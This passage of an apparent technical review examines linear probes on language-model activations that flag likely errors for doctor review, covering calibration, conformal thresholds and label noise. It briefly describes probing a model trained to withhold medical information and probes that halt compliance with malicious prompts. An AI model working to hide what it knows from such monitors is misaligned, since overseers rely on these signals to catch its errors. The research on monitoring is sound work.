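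This is the best evidence in the study for a signal that transfers, but the result varied across individual models and divisions, from a gain of 0.058 to a loss of 0.120. Performance also differed between specialties for reasons unrelated to transfer, ranging from 0.710 in rheumatology to 0.859 in nephrology when pooled over all models and styles. Mishra and colleagues attribute this difference to vocabulary, since kidney disease has distinctive terms such as creatinine, while joint pain and fatigue occur in many conditions. A hospital that checked only the overall figure could miss that the probe worked much less well in rheumatology.

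The probe did at least as well on questions about rare diseases as on those about common ones, for every model and style. However, a keyword search found only 38 rare-disease questions, and it would miss any that described the disease by its symptoms without naming it. The result is mild evidence against the worry that a probe fails first on unusual diagnoses.

### Different exams

The two exam changes use MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions, and MMLU-medical, which covers five subjects including anatomy and clinical knowledge. Mishra and colleagues applied the MedQA probe to both without refitting it, then tried to explain why it did so much worse on MedMCQA.

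The researchers first suspected the format of the questions, because MedQA describes a patient at length and MedMCQA often asks a single short question. They had Sonnet rewrite 100 MedMCQA questions as patient descriptions, which raised the average length from 14 words to 58, and kept the answers unchanged. AUROC was 0.559 on the rewritten questions and 0.561 on the original MedMCQA, so question format doesn't explain the loss. Style and specialty couldn't explain all of it either, because even the worst-case sum of their losses was 0.149, less than the total of 0.21. The remaining explanation was how each exam's questions are constructed, particularly how the exam writers choose wrong options.

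The sum of 0.149 relies on style losses measured with a flexible choice of layer. With the textbook-chosen layer, style and specialty add up to 0.191, which is nearly the whole drop. The argument by elimination also has to account for the wording of the answers, which differed between the tests. Sonnet had rewritten the answers in the MedQA data, but the MedMCQA and MMLU-medical answers were in their original form.

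| Test set | Answers | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, textbook style | rewritten | 0.78 |
| MedMCQA, questions and answers rewritten | rewritten | 0.73 |
| MMLU-medical | original | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA | original | 0.56 |
| MedMCQA, only questions rewritten | original | 0.56 |
| MedQA, with a separate probe fitted on original answers | original | 0.65 |

The second and fifth rows use the same 100 MedMCQA items. Rewriting the answers as well as the questions raised AUROC from 0.559 to 0.727, even though the wrong options kept their meaning. So the exam authors' choice of wrong options can't explain most of the drop, unless rewriting made those options easier to spot.

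The probe may well have relied partly on answer length. Sonnet tended to make right answers somewhat longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.77 on the rewritten styles, compared with 0.52 on original MedMCQA answers. Mishra and colleagues argue that length doesn't affect any of their comparisons because all the inputs were built in the same way, but that isn't true of the two other exams, MedMCQA and MMLU-medical. The probe does more than count words, since a separate probe fitted and tested on MedQA's original answers still averaged 0.653, while word count scored 0.52. That 0.653 is the fairer baseline for a test on original answers. Compared with it, the loss on MMLU-medical disappears and the loss on MedMCQA shrinks to about 0.09.

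That comparison is rough because it involves two different probes. A better test would fit a probe on some original MedMCQA items and test it on others from the same exam, but Mishra and colleagues don't report this test. Without it, we can't rule out that the small models know too little about those questions for any probe to succeed. A probe fitted on original MedMCQA scored 0.670 on MMLU-medical, so the dataset does contain some usable signal. It scored only 0.607 on MedQA, so the exams still don't look interchangeable.

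A hospital can at least control the form of the model's answers. If the model returns diagnoses as three-word phrases, a probe fitted on full sentences is a poor choice, even when both concern the same patients. Similarity to the probe's training text doesn't ensure good performance either. Within MMLU-medical, the long patient descriptions in professional medicine resemble MedQA most, yet that subject had the lowest AUROC of the five (0.647, with the layer chosen on the test set). Clinical knowledge, with questions of about 11 words, had the highest (0.724).

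### Asking the model instead

The prompt already asks the model whether an answer is correct, so the model's own confidence in "yes" is an obvious competitor to the probe. Mishra and colleagues computed it as

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

using the probabilities of the first token of the reply. This needs no labels and no fitting.

Averaged over the four styles, the probe beat P(True) by about 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the two were within 0.01. On clinical notes, P(True) beat the probe on all four models, averaging 0.722 to the probe's 0.704. The 0.704 appears to include notes about questions the probe was fitted on. On new questions the probe averaged 0.631, so its real disadvantage on notes is probably larger.

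Mishra and colleagues consider speed the probe's remaining advantage, because it gives a score before the model generates any answer. The saving is small because P(True) doesn't require a generated reply either. It uses the probability of the first token, which is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt. If the system asks a second question to check an answer it has already produced, both methods need that extra pass.

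The probe clearly beat two untrained methods other than P(True). Its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of self-consistency, which measured how many of three sampled replies agreed with the model's main reply, and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are. Both are weak baselines when the reply is just yes or no. Based on the comparison with P(True), the stronger baseline, a hospital with a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model has little reason to fit a probe for notes. It is unclear whether the same is true of larger models.

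### Discharge notes from a real hospital

The clinical notes in this benchmark are exam questions written in shorthand. A real record also contains section headings, pasted laboratory values, old text copied from earlier notes, and standard phrases that differ between hospitals. A probe can learn any of these features that happen to accompany errors.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) studied this kind of shortcut on 49,832 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one Boston hospital. The models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, were small text encoders that don't write answers. They predicted a medical outcome, death within 30 days of leaving hospital, rather than a language model's errors. This outcome occurred in about 3.7% of cases.

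They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation vector into a few active features out of thousands. A language model looked at the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and labelled what the feature responded to. If it called a feature a formatting or de-identification artifact in three separate runs, and never linked it to mortality, the researchers removed the feature from every token's activations:

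h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ.

Here zⱼ is the activation of artifact feature j, dⱼ is its direction in activation space, and the sum covers all artifact features. The removed features included line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. They then trained the layers above on the corrected activations.

Removing formatting-related features at layer 11 of ClinicalBERT raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858 with the better of the two main autoencoder designs. Removing the visible artifacts from the text before training is much simpler and did almost as well, at 0.855. In Clinical-Longformer, removing the features at layer 8 lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.856 to about 0.853. Formatting evidently influences some models, but suppressing it doesn't reliably improve how well they rank cases.

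Some shortcuts may also remain after the correction. In the corrected ClinicalBERT model, one of the features that pushed predictions most strongly towards death responded to notes of a "soft" abdomen, which is a normal finding. No doctor checked the artifact labels, and Mu and Chen acknowledge that some formatting may carry real clinical information. A long medication list, for example, gives some indication of how ill a patient is.

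One of their baselines is similar to the probes in this debate. It is a linear classifier on frozen activations, averaged over the note, with the artifact features removed. Its AUROC was between 0.835 and 0.851, compared with 0.825 to 0.867 for retraining the upper layers without any correction. A linear probe can therefore find useful information in real discharge notes. The experiment had no matching probe with the artifacts left in, so it doesn't show how much templates mislead a probe.

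Mu and Chen also applied their models to 42,548 notes in MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care at the same hospital from 2001 to 2012, when the templates, doctors and record system were different. Without further training, the uncorrected models lost only 0.005 to 0.021 of AUROC. This is encouraging evidence that the models tolerate changes over time, but both encoders had been trained on MIMIC text, and Mu and Chen don't regard the comparison as a test of distribution shift. The label, death, also means the same thing in every database, whereas the label "this answer is wrong" depends on the model and the question. Mu and Chen report no results for the frozen probe on the older notes.

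### A probe that words can beat

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) gives a more discouraging result for probes on published medical claims. It tests whether activations show how well a claim is supported, on a four-level scale from high to very low. This is different from whether the claim is true, since a well-supported claim can turn out to be false. Tayebi Arasteh fitted logistic probes on 22 open models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, using 20,611 graded claims from trial reports, public-health recommendations and practices that later trials had overturned.

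The median AUROC was 0.718, averaged over the four levels. A classifier that used only counts of words and short letter sequences scored 0.789, and adding the activations made it worse on every model. The activations may still contain information beyond the words, because a loss from adding information usually means overfitting. But a hospital could have built a better classifier without access to the model's activations.

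When asked directly for the grade, the models were right about 22% of the time, compared with 47% for the probe. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry information that doesn't appear in their answers. The ranking results support this, because the stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones. However, always guessing "low" would have been right slightly more often than the probe, since 48.5% of the claims in the test set were graded "low".

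The probe transferred poorly to new clinical topics and grading systems. On topics left out of training, the median AUROC fell to 0.58, ranging from 0.39 to 1.00 across topics. The 1.00 came from a topic where recognising a claim's source was enough to give its grade. A probe fitted on two grading systems and tested on a third had an AUROC of 0.52, about chance.

Part of that last failure comes from the labels. One system grades national recommendations, another grades community programmes, and the third ranks single trials by risk of bias. A "low" grade means something slightly different in each, so even a perfect representation of evidence strength would transfer imperfectly. Error labels from two hospitals could differ in the same way if one counts an omitted diagnosis as an error and the other doesn't.

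### Changes that these studies leave untested

None of these three studies tests a probe for a language model's errors on real patient records. Mishra and colleagues leave real clinical text to future work, Mu and Chen predict deaths, and Tayebi Arasteh uses published claims. McKenzie and colleagues' probes scored how high the stakes were in medical text, not how likely the model was to make a mistake. The figures of 0.095 for style and 0.031 for specialty therefore can't be used to estimate how much performance an error probe would lose in a hospital.

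Moving a probe between hospitals would change the templates, patients and local abbreviations all at once, and Mu and Chen had notes from only one institution. Moving it from discharge notes to radiology reports or nursing notes would also change the questions the model has to answer. The specialty result is of little use for predicting the effect of that change, because every question in that test had the same exam format.

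Copied text can inflate a probe's test score. Suppose a wrong diagnosis appears in one note and doctors paste it into the next nine. If the model repeats the mistake each time, the builder has ten wrong answers but only one independent example of an error. A random split would put some copies in the training data and others in the test data, and the probe could score well by recognising the passage. Keeping all of a patient's notes on one side of the split, as Mu and Chen did, prevents this for text copied within one patient's record. It doesn't help when a department pastes a standard paragraph into the notes of hundreds of patients, so the builder would also have to look for near-identical passages across patients.

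## Whether the probe's probabilities and threshold survive a shift

Most of the comparisons so far measure AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A deferral system compares each score with a fixed threshold, so it can get much worse while the probe's AUROC stays the same.

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 2,000 notes, and its probe gives only two scores. It gives 0.02 to 31% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, and 0.15 to the rest. Both scores match the true risk of error. With the threshold at 0.05, the system answers the notes that score 0.02 and sends the others to a doctor. Then the mix of patients changes and the model is wrong on 20% of notes, but the probe still gives 0.02 to the same shares of wrong and right answers.

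| | Model wrong on 5% | Model wrong on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Notes answered without review | 1,551 | 1,404 |
| Errors among them | 31 | 124 |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Notes reviewed | 449 | 596 |
| Reviews that find an error | 15% | 46% |

AUROC doesn't change because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how many there are of each. The doctor also finds 69% of the errors in both periods. But four times as many errors go out unread, and a score of 0.02 now means a risk of 8.8%. At the costs used earlier, the doctor should read every note. The hospital's best clue is in the last row, where the share of reviews that find an error suddenly triples.

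### Correcting the score for a new error rate

This example is a pure prior shift, and simple arithmetic can repair it. Let π be the share of wrong answers in the data used to fit the probe, and let f(h | wrong) and f(h | right) describe how often wrong and right answers produce the activations h. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an error as

P(wrong | h) / P(right | h) = [f(h | wrong) / f(h | right)] × [π / (1 − π)].

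If the share of wrong answers changes to π′ and nothing else does, the first factor stays the same. Therefore

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

For a logistic probe, this only adds a constant to b. The weights and the order of the cases don't change.

If a probe was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the class odds in training were 1. A score of 0.5 also means the odds that an answer is wrong are 1. If only 5% of answers are wrong in use, the class odds fall to 1/19, so the corrected odds for that score are 1/19 and the risk is 0.05. Skipping the correction in this case would only cause unnecessary reviews.

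The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, is more dangerous. When errors rise from 5% to 20%, the class odds go from 1/19 to 1/4, so every note's odds must be multiplied by 4.75. For a note that scored 0.02, the odds rise from 1/49 to 0.097, which is a risk of about 0.09. A note that scored 0.05 now has a risk of 0.20. To keep the threshold at a true risk of 0.05, the hospital would have to lower the cutoff on the old scores to 0.011.

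The correction needs the new error rate. Checking a random sample of notes would provide it, and under a pure prior shift the hospital can also estimate it without new labels. In the example, the share of notes sent to the doctor rises from 22% to 29.8%. The probe flags 69% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so

0.69π′ + 0.20(1 − π′) = 0.298,

which gives π′ = 0.20.

### When the correction fails

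All of this assumes that, within the wrong answers and within the right answers, activations are distributed as before. That is true when builders balanced the fitting data by drawing at random from each class. It is less plausible when a model starts making more errors, because whatever caused the errors may also have changed the activations within each group. For example, if the new errors come from a kind of note the hospital rarely saw before, the activations for wrong answers will be distributed differently.

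The correction can go badly wrong when a new drug guideline changes which answers are right. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of the 2,000 notes, and the guideline makes another 60 of its answers wrong, all on notes that score 0.02. The activations don't change, so the share of flagged notes stays at 22%, and the estimate without labels still gives an error rate of 5%. A random check would find the true rate, 8%, and the formula would then raise the score of 0.02 to 0.033. The actual average risk for those notes is 5.9%, but the system would keep answering them. No threshold can separate the 60 newly wrong answers from the rest, because all 1,551 notes in that group have the same score.

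For the probes of Mishra and colleagues, the formula can correct only part of the shift. It can adjust for half of their cases being wrong by design, but not for the differences between wrong options written for an exam and a model's own errors.

### Three ways to get better probabilities

Platt scaling and isotonic regression leave the probe alone and convert its scores into better probabilities, using labelled cases kept out of the fitting. In its usual form, Platt scaling takes the raw score z = w·h + b and computes

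q = sigmoid(az + c).

Platt scaling multiplies the probe's log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant c, both fitted by logistic regression on the held-out cases. If the probe is overconfident, a is below 1, which pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. The constant c changes all the odds by the same factor, so Platt scaling on local data also corrects for prior shift. Because it estimates only two numbers, it can work with few cases, but it can't correct a probe that is overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another.

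Isotonic regression allows any relation between score and probability as long as the probability never falls when the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and averages the outcomes of neighbours that are in the wrong order. For example, if six cases sorted by score have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 (where 1 is an error), the second to fourth are out of order, so it averages them and the fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. The lowest score now has an error probability of 0 on the evidence of a single case. Isotonic regression needs much more data than Platt scaling to avoid this.

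The third option is to fit the probe for calibration from the start, as Radharapu and colleagues do by minimising the Brier score. If a case has a true error probability of q and the probe says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = q. So the probe does best by giving the true probability. The same is true of the usual logistic loss, and the two differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If the model's answer is wrong, lowering the probe's score from 0.10 to 0.01 doubles the logistic loss from 2.3 to 4.6, while the Brier score goes from 0.81 to 0.98. A few badly misjudged cases therefore have less influence on a Brier-trained probe.

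Which loss works better seems to depend on the model. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* compared losses for linear probes in 15 combinations of dataset and image model, and found that results varied by model family and no loss was best everywhere. Every loss also rewards good probabilities only on the fitting data, so none of them adjusts the probe for a different error rate.

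### Calibration on medical exam questions

Mishra and colleagues tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on held-out questions, fitting each correction on half of them and testing it on the other half. The table gives mean ECE over their four models.

| Style | Raw | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
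| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed 60% of the measured error, and isotonic regression removed about 30%. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression overfitted the small sample. That can't be the whole explanation, because the textbook sample was just as small and the two methods did almost equally well on it. It is unclear from their description whether Mishra and colleagues fitted the corrections on textbook answers and applied them to all four styles. If they did, the change of style would explain the difference.

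Only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, a common standard for good calibration. But each test had only about 100 cases, or ten per bin if the scores were spread evenly. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 in such a test, since ten cases rarely contain exactly the expected number of errors. The textbook result of 0.086 after Platt scaling is therefore about as good as a test of this size could show. The raw scores are poorly calibrated even allowing for this, with a mean ECE of 0.29 on the full set of 200 cases.

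Platt scaling never changes the order of a probe's scores, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. For a question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 for correctness and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling made these less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

The same pair shows why rescaling on balanced data isn't enough for a hospital. A raw score can't exceed 1, so after the rescaling hardly any answer could score above 0.795. Nearly every answer would therefore have an estimated risk of error of at least 20%, and with a threshold of 0.05 the doctor would read everything. If 5% of answers were wrong in use, the correction for prior shift would lower the two risks to 1.3% and 14%. The threshold would then be usable, though in this case the doctor would check the right answer and the wrong one would go out unchecked.

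### A cutoff that moves with the writing style

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the best threshold in each style, the one with the largest gap between the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. For Llama-3-8B, this threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one style doesn't transfer to another.

The range of best cutoffs somewhat exaggerates the problem. Each cutoff was chosen on the test questions, and the probe's layer could also differ between styles, so the scores weren't all on the same scale. The best cutoff also varies a lot when many others are nearly as good. In the patient style, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.97 raised accuracy by only 3 points.

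Keeping the cutoff fixed at 0.5 is more informative. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Mishra and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B.

| Style | Best cutoff | Wrong answers accepted at 0.5 | Right answers flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.64 | 26% | 26% |
| Patient | 0.97 | 22% | 49% |
| Clinical note | 1.00 | 65% | 16% |
| Colloquial | 0.04 | 19% | 55% |

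The same cutoff flags three quarters of the wrong answers in textbook style but only one third of them in clinical notes. In colloquial text, it also flags more than half of the right answers. Prior shift can't explain these differences, because every style has equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Moving the cutoff for clinical notes to its best value would reduce the share of wrong answers accepted from 65% to 23%, but it would also flag 47% of the right answers. A new threshold corrects for the change in the scale of the scores but doesn't improve the probe's poorer ranking of answers. The hospital would need labelled notes to choose the threshold, and it might need separate thresholds for wards and outpatient clinics if they write notes differently.

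### The 96% claim for PING

Mishra and colleagues recommend building calibration into the probe, and cite PING, a system they say reduced ECE on MedMCQA by up to 96%. Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues (2025) describe PING in the preprint *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*. In the abstract, they report 96% as the largest reduction across several models and benchmarks, including MedMCQA, but don't say that the figure comes from MedMCQA. A 96% reduction would also matter much more to a hospital if ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.02 than if it fell from 0.05 to 0.002, where the benefit would be small.

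PING's probes also serve a different purpose. The documentation for *Pingkit*, the Tatonetti Lab software that accompanies PING, describes two built-in types of probe, both small, nonlinear neural networks. Its worked example trains one on 5,000 exam questions to predict which option, A to D, is correct. The probe's prediction replaces the model's answer, and its probabilities describe confidence in that prediction. A hospital could use them to decide which multiple-choice questions to defer to a human, but not to find errors in a letter that the model wrote.

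Berkowitz and colleagues tested PING on a model that its developers had trained to withhold medical information. PING recovered 87% of the lost performance on MedMCQA, although the model's own answers scored zero. This is good evidence that activations can hold medical knowledge that the model doesn't express, but it isn't evidence that the probe's probabilities stay accurate on new data.

### Too cautious on easy cases

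Radharapu and colleagues tested calibrated probes on new data. They fitted the probes to predict whether a model's verdict on two competing answers was right, then applied them unchanged to JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, and RewardBench, an easier set with many chat conversations. The baselines were the confidence the model stated in words and the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority. The table gives ECE averaged over six models, calculated from the individual scores they report.

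| Method | Objective tasks like the fitting data | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.042 | 0.085 | 0.129 |
| Stated confidence | 0.134 | 0.162 | 0.040 |
| Majority of ten verdicts | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.082 |

On JudgeBench, the probe's calibration error doubled but was still about half that of the alternatives. On RewardBench, the probe was the worst of the three methods on average because it was too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the models are more accurate on RewardBench, so their stated confidence, which is usually too high, is about right there. One 8-billion-parameter model's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench, so testing only on RewardBench would have made the model look almost perfectly calibrated.

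They regard caution as an advantage in medicine, where wrong answers can do serious harm. But the caution may come from the data more than from the probe. If a model is right 70% of the time on the fitting data and 90% of the time on an easier set, prior shift alone would make the scores too low on the easier set. A verdict scored at 0.70 would have a 90% chance of being right. On a harder set, the same probe would be overconfident for the same reason, so a probe that was cautious with easy questions may not be cautious with the hardest patients.

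Correcting for the new error rate might have fixed much of the problem on RewardBench, but Radharapu and colleagues don't report testing this in these comparisons. Their results suggest that a probe can keep fairly good probabilities when the tasks are related and it has over 10,000 training examples, though few hospitals will have that many labelled errors.

### Keeping the threshold adjustable

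Before the current probes were developed, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied abstention under domain shift in question answering. They trained a separate predictor to decide when the model should abstain, and the system withheld an answer when the predictor's confidence was below a threshold. According to *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the predictor used features such as text length and the model's output probabilities. Activations give a predictor far more information, including more that is specific to one dataset.

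The alternative to a probe is to train the model itself to say "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same coverage, on three models and three sets of factual questions. For the probe approach, they trained each model only to answer correctly, then fitted a probe to decide which answers to withhold. Its selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of the best of three methods that train the model to abstain, but it was lower in only 17 of the 27 comparisons with that method.

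For a hospital, control over how often the model defers matters more than the small difference in risk. If errors on a ward rise from 5% to 20%, a hospital with a probe can change the threshold the same day. A model trained to abstain has one answer rate, which barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. They also found that training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, while a probe refitted after that training distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before. Refitting the probe after a model update therefore looks safer than relying on output probabilities.

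### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A calibrated probability is an estimate and doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. Conformal methods set the threshold so that a stated error limit holds however good or bad the probe is, provided that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

For example, a hospital might want at most a share α of the model's wrong answers to go out without a doctor reading them. It collects n past cases where the model was wrong and sorts them by probe score. It sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, and lets the model answer only cases that score below it. If a new wrong answer is drawn in the same way as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among them. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α. With 99 past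 errors and α = 0.10, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A probe whose scores were unrelated to errors would also meet this limit, but it would send about 90% of all cases to the doctor.

This guarantee concerns the share of errors that get through, so it survives a pure prior shift, just as the doctor in the first example found 69% of errors in both periods. A limit on selective risk doesn't survive, because selective risk depends on how common errors are. Establishing such a limit also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the risk below a given threshold is under 5%, the hospital has to check 59 randomly chosen notes below it and find no errors. Even if the true risk is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of finding none.

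Both guarantees require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from one fixed population are exchangeable. Notes from January and March aren't exchangeable if a guideline changed in between, and neither are ten notes that contain the same pasted paragraph. Ashok and May set their thresholds by a conformal method, and one use they propose is stopping a model that is about to comply with a malicious prompt. People who write such prompts keep changing them, so exchangeability is a risky assumption there.

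The guarantee also holds only on average. A limit of 10% could hold for the hospital as a whole while the system misses 2% of errors in cardiology and 30% in dermatology. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each specialty, but each would need its own collection of errors.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues present a benchmark that applies conformal prediction to medical questions, alters the questions, and gives the model an explicit option to abstain. They find that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain when they are uncertain.

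### Weighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, a hospital can keep its old labelled cases and count them differently. Each case gets the weight

v(h) = (how common h is now) / (how common h was then),

and the threshold comes from weighted counts. Suppose that intensive care supplied 10% of the old cases and supplies 50% of the new ones, and that nothing else differs. Each old intensive-care case then counts 5 times and each of the others 0.56 times. The price is precision, because a few cases now dominate the result. A hundred old cases weighted like this are worth about 36 unweighted ones.

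The weights are much harder to get for real activations, because nobody can count how often a particular vector of 4,096 numbers occurs. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and convert its output into weights. Activations make this task too easy. Sahoo and colleagues' probe, described earlier, separated three benchmarks perfectly. If a classifier can do the same with old and new notes, almost every old case gets a weight near zero, which leaves almost no data for setting the threshold. Weighting also can't help when the old data contain no intensive-care notes, or when the relation between activations and errors has changed.

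### Adjusting the threshold in use

A system can adjust its threshold as feedback arrives, without trying to predict the shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the assumption of exchangeability. Its method allows questions to change in any way, even if an opponent picks them after studying the system's earlier behaviour. The only feedback it needs is a thumbs up or down on the answers the system gives.

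The method keeps a list of candidate thresholds, each with a weight. For every question, it picks a threshold at random according to the weights, answers or abstains, and then reduces the weights of the thresholds that did badly. Up to a common scale, a right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs λ and an abstention costs 1 + λα, where α is the target for selective risk. Answering is then cheaper than abstaining when the probability of error is below

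α + 1/λ.

This is Chow's rule with penalties derived from a target. Lee and colleagues suggest setting λ to √T, where T is the number of questions. With 10,000 questions and a target of 5%, the break-even risk is 6%.

Feedback on one answer applies to many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8 and the user marks the answer as wrong, the method lowers the weight of every threshold below 0.8, because each would have let that answer through. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, this makes the bound on the system's losses while learning about 32 times smaller. Lee and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions and simulated dialogues, and report that it kept selective risk under control while answering a competitive share of questions.

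The guarantee is loose for small numbers of cases. It allows the error rate to exceed the target by 1/√T, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 1 point for 10,000, plus a further amount for learning. A clinic with 1,000 notes and a target of 5% could have an error rate above 8% without violating the guarantee. The limit also applies to the average over the whole period, so a system that answers equally many notes each month meets a 5% target for the year if its error rate is 2% for nine months and 14% for the next three.

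Lack of feedback is the larger obstacle in a hospital. Lee and colleagues assume that users judge the answers they receive, while nobody learns whether a withheld answer would have been right. In a hospital, the doctor instead reads the deferred notes and can see whether the model's draft was wrong, while the answered notes go into the record unread, so a lack of reported errors doesn't show that they were correct. Other deployments can have even less feedback. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* describes one with no correctness labels at all. To use online updating, the hospital would have to check a random sample of the answered notes. If it checked 2% of them and 5% of those contained errors, it would find one error for every 1,000 notes answered, so the threshold would respond slowly to a sudden change.

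## What wrong labels do to the probe and to the measured results

To refit a probe, rescale its scores or check a sample of answered notes, someone has to judge whether each answer was right, and some of those judgments will be wrong. Some mistakes only shift the threshold, but others make the probe rank risky notes as safe, and a test that uses labels from the same source won't reveal that problem.

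### Where clinical labels come from

An error label usually comes from comparing the model's answer with some reference. Each kind of reference has its own weaknesses:

- Billing codes record what a hospital charged for. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016), in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, call them generally unreliable as a gold standard, although they still use them to compare methods. Codes also omit diagnoses that nobody made. Around 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or hypertension are undiagnosed, according to Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*.
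- Rule-based extractors search a record for particular phrases or drugs. They cost little to run, but unusual wording can defeat them, and two sets of rules can disagree about the same report.
- Clinicians disagree with one another, especially about what would have happened to a patient under different care.
- Language models can act as judges. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had a large commercial model judge whether answers agreed with their source documents, and it was right 74.9% of the time. Their trained human annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed, so each answer received several votes.
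- Outcomes can depend on treatment. If doctors withdraw life support, the patient's death doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered.

These weaknesses can produce two opposite labeling mistakes. If the model correctly finds pneumonia in a note but the billing code omits it, the model's correct answer gets the label "wrong". If the model and the code both omit it, the model's error gets the label "right". The second mistake is more dangerous for deferral because it trains the probe to score a risky note as safe.

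### Mistakes that depend only on whether the answer was right

Label noise can be random, class-dependent or case-dependent. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Class-dependent noise flips the labels of right and wrong answers with different probabilities. Under case-dependent noise, the probability also depends on the input.

Class-dependent noise is simple enough to work out exactly. Let r1 be the share of errors that the labeller marks as right, and r0 the share of right answers that the labeller marks as wrong. If a case has a true error probability of p, it can get the label "wrong" because the answer is wrong and the labeller notices, with probability (1 − r1)p, or because the answer is right and the labeller objects anyway, with probability r0(1 − p). A probe that fits its labels perfectly therefore learns

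(1 − r1)p + r0(1 − p) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)p.

Suppose labellers never object to a right answer but miss 40% of errors, so r0 = 0 and r1 = 0.4. The probe then learns 0.6p, so a score of 0.05 means a true risk of 0.083. With the threshold at 0.05, notes with a true risk between 5% and 8.3% go out unread. At the costs used earlier, answering a note with a 7% risk costs 1.4 on average, while reviewing it costs 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 fixes the problem. The damage from the noise depends on how many notes fall in that band. The earlier example of 1,000 notes has none, so the noise changes no decisions there.

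The opposite mistake leads to unnecessary reviews. If labellers find every error but also mark 5% of right answers as wrong, the probe learns to predict 0.05 + 0.95p, where p is the true probability of error. That is never below 0.05, so the doctor reads every answer.

In both cases the notes stay in the same order, because r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)p rises with p as long as r0 + r1 is less than 1. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on telling gamma rays from other particles, likewise treats finding the threshold as the only difficulty, since a good scoring function can be learned directly from noisy labels.

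Label noise can distort predicted probabilities while barely changing accuracy. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), a small neural network had an accuracy of 0.984 with random label noise and 0.992 without it, but the noise made its predicted probabilities clearly less certain. Under the formula, if random noise flips 20% of labels, a note with no risk scores 0.20 and a note that certainly contains an error scores 0.80. A cutoff of 0.5 still separates them, but a cutoff of 0.05 sends both to the doctor.

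A real logistic probe may not keep the order this well. With r1 = 0.4, the learned probability should level off at 0.6, but a logistic curve always continues towards 1, so fitting may change the probe's direction to compensate. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) states that even mild random noise can leave a linear model little better than guessing. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) attributes this result to Long and Servedio, who proved it for a family of convex losses. Their proof shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't establish that it is typical.

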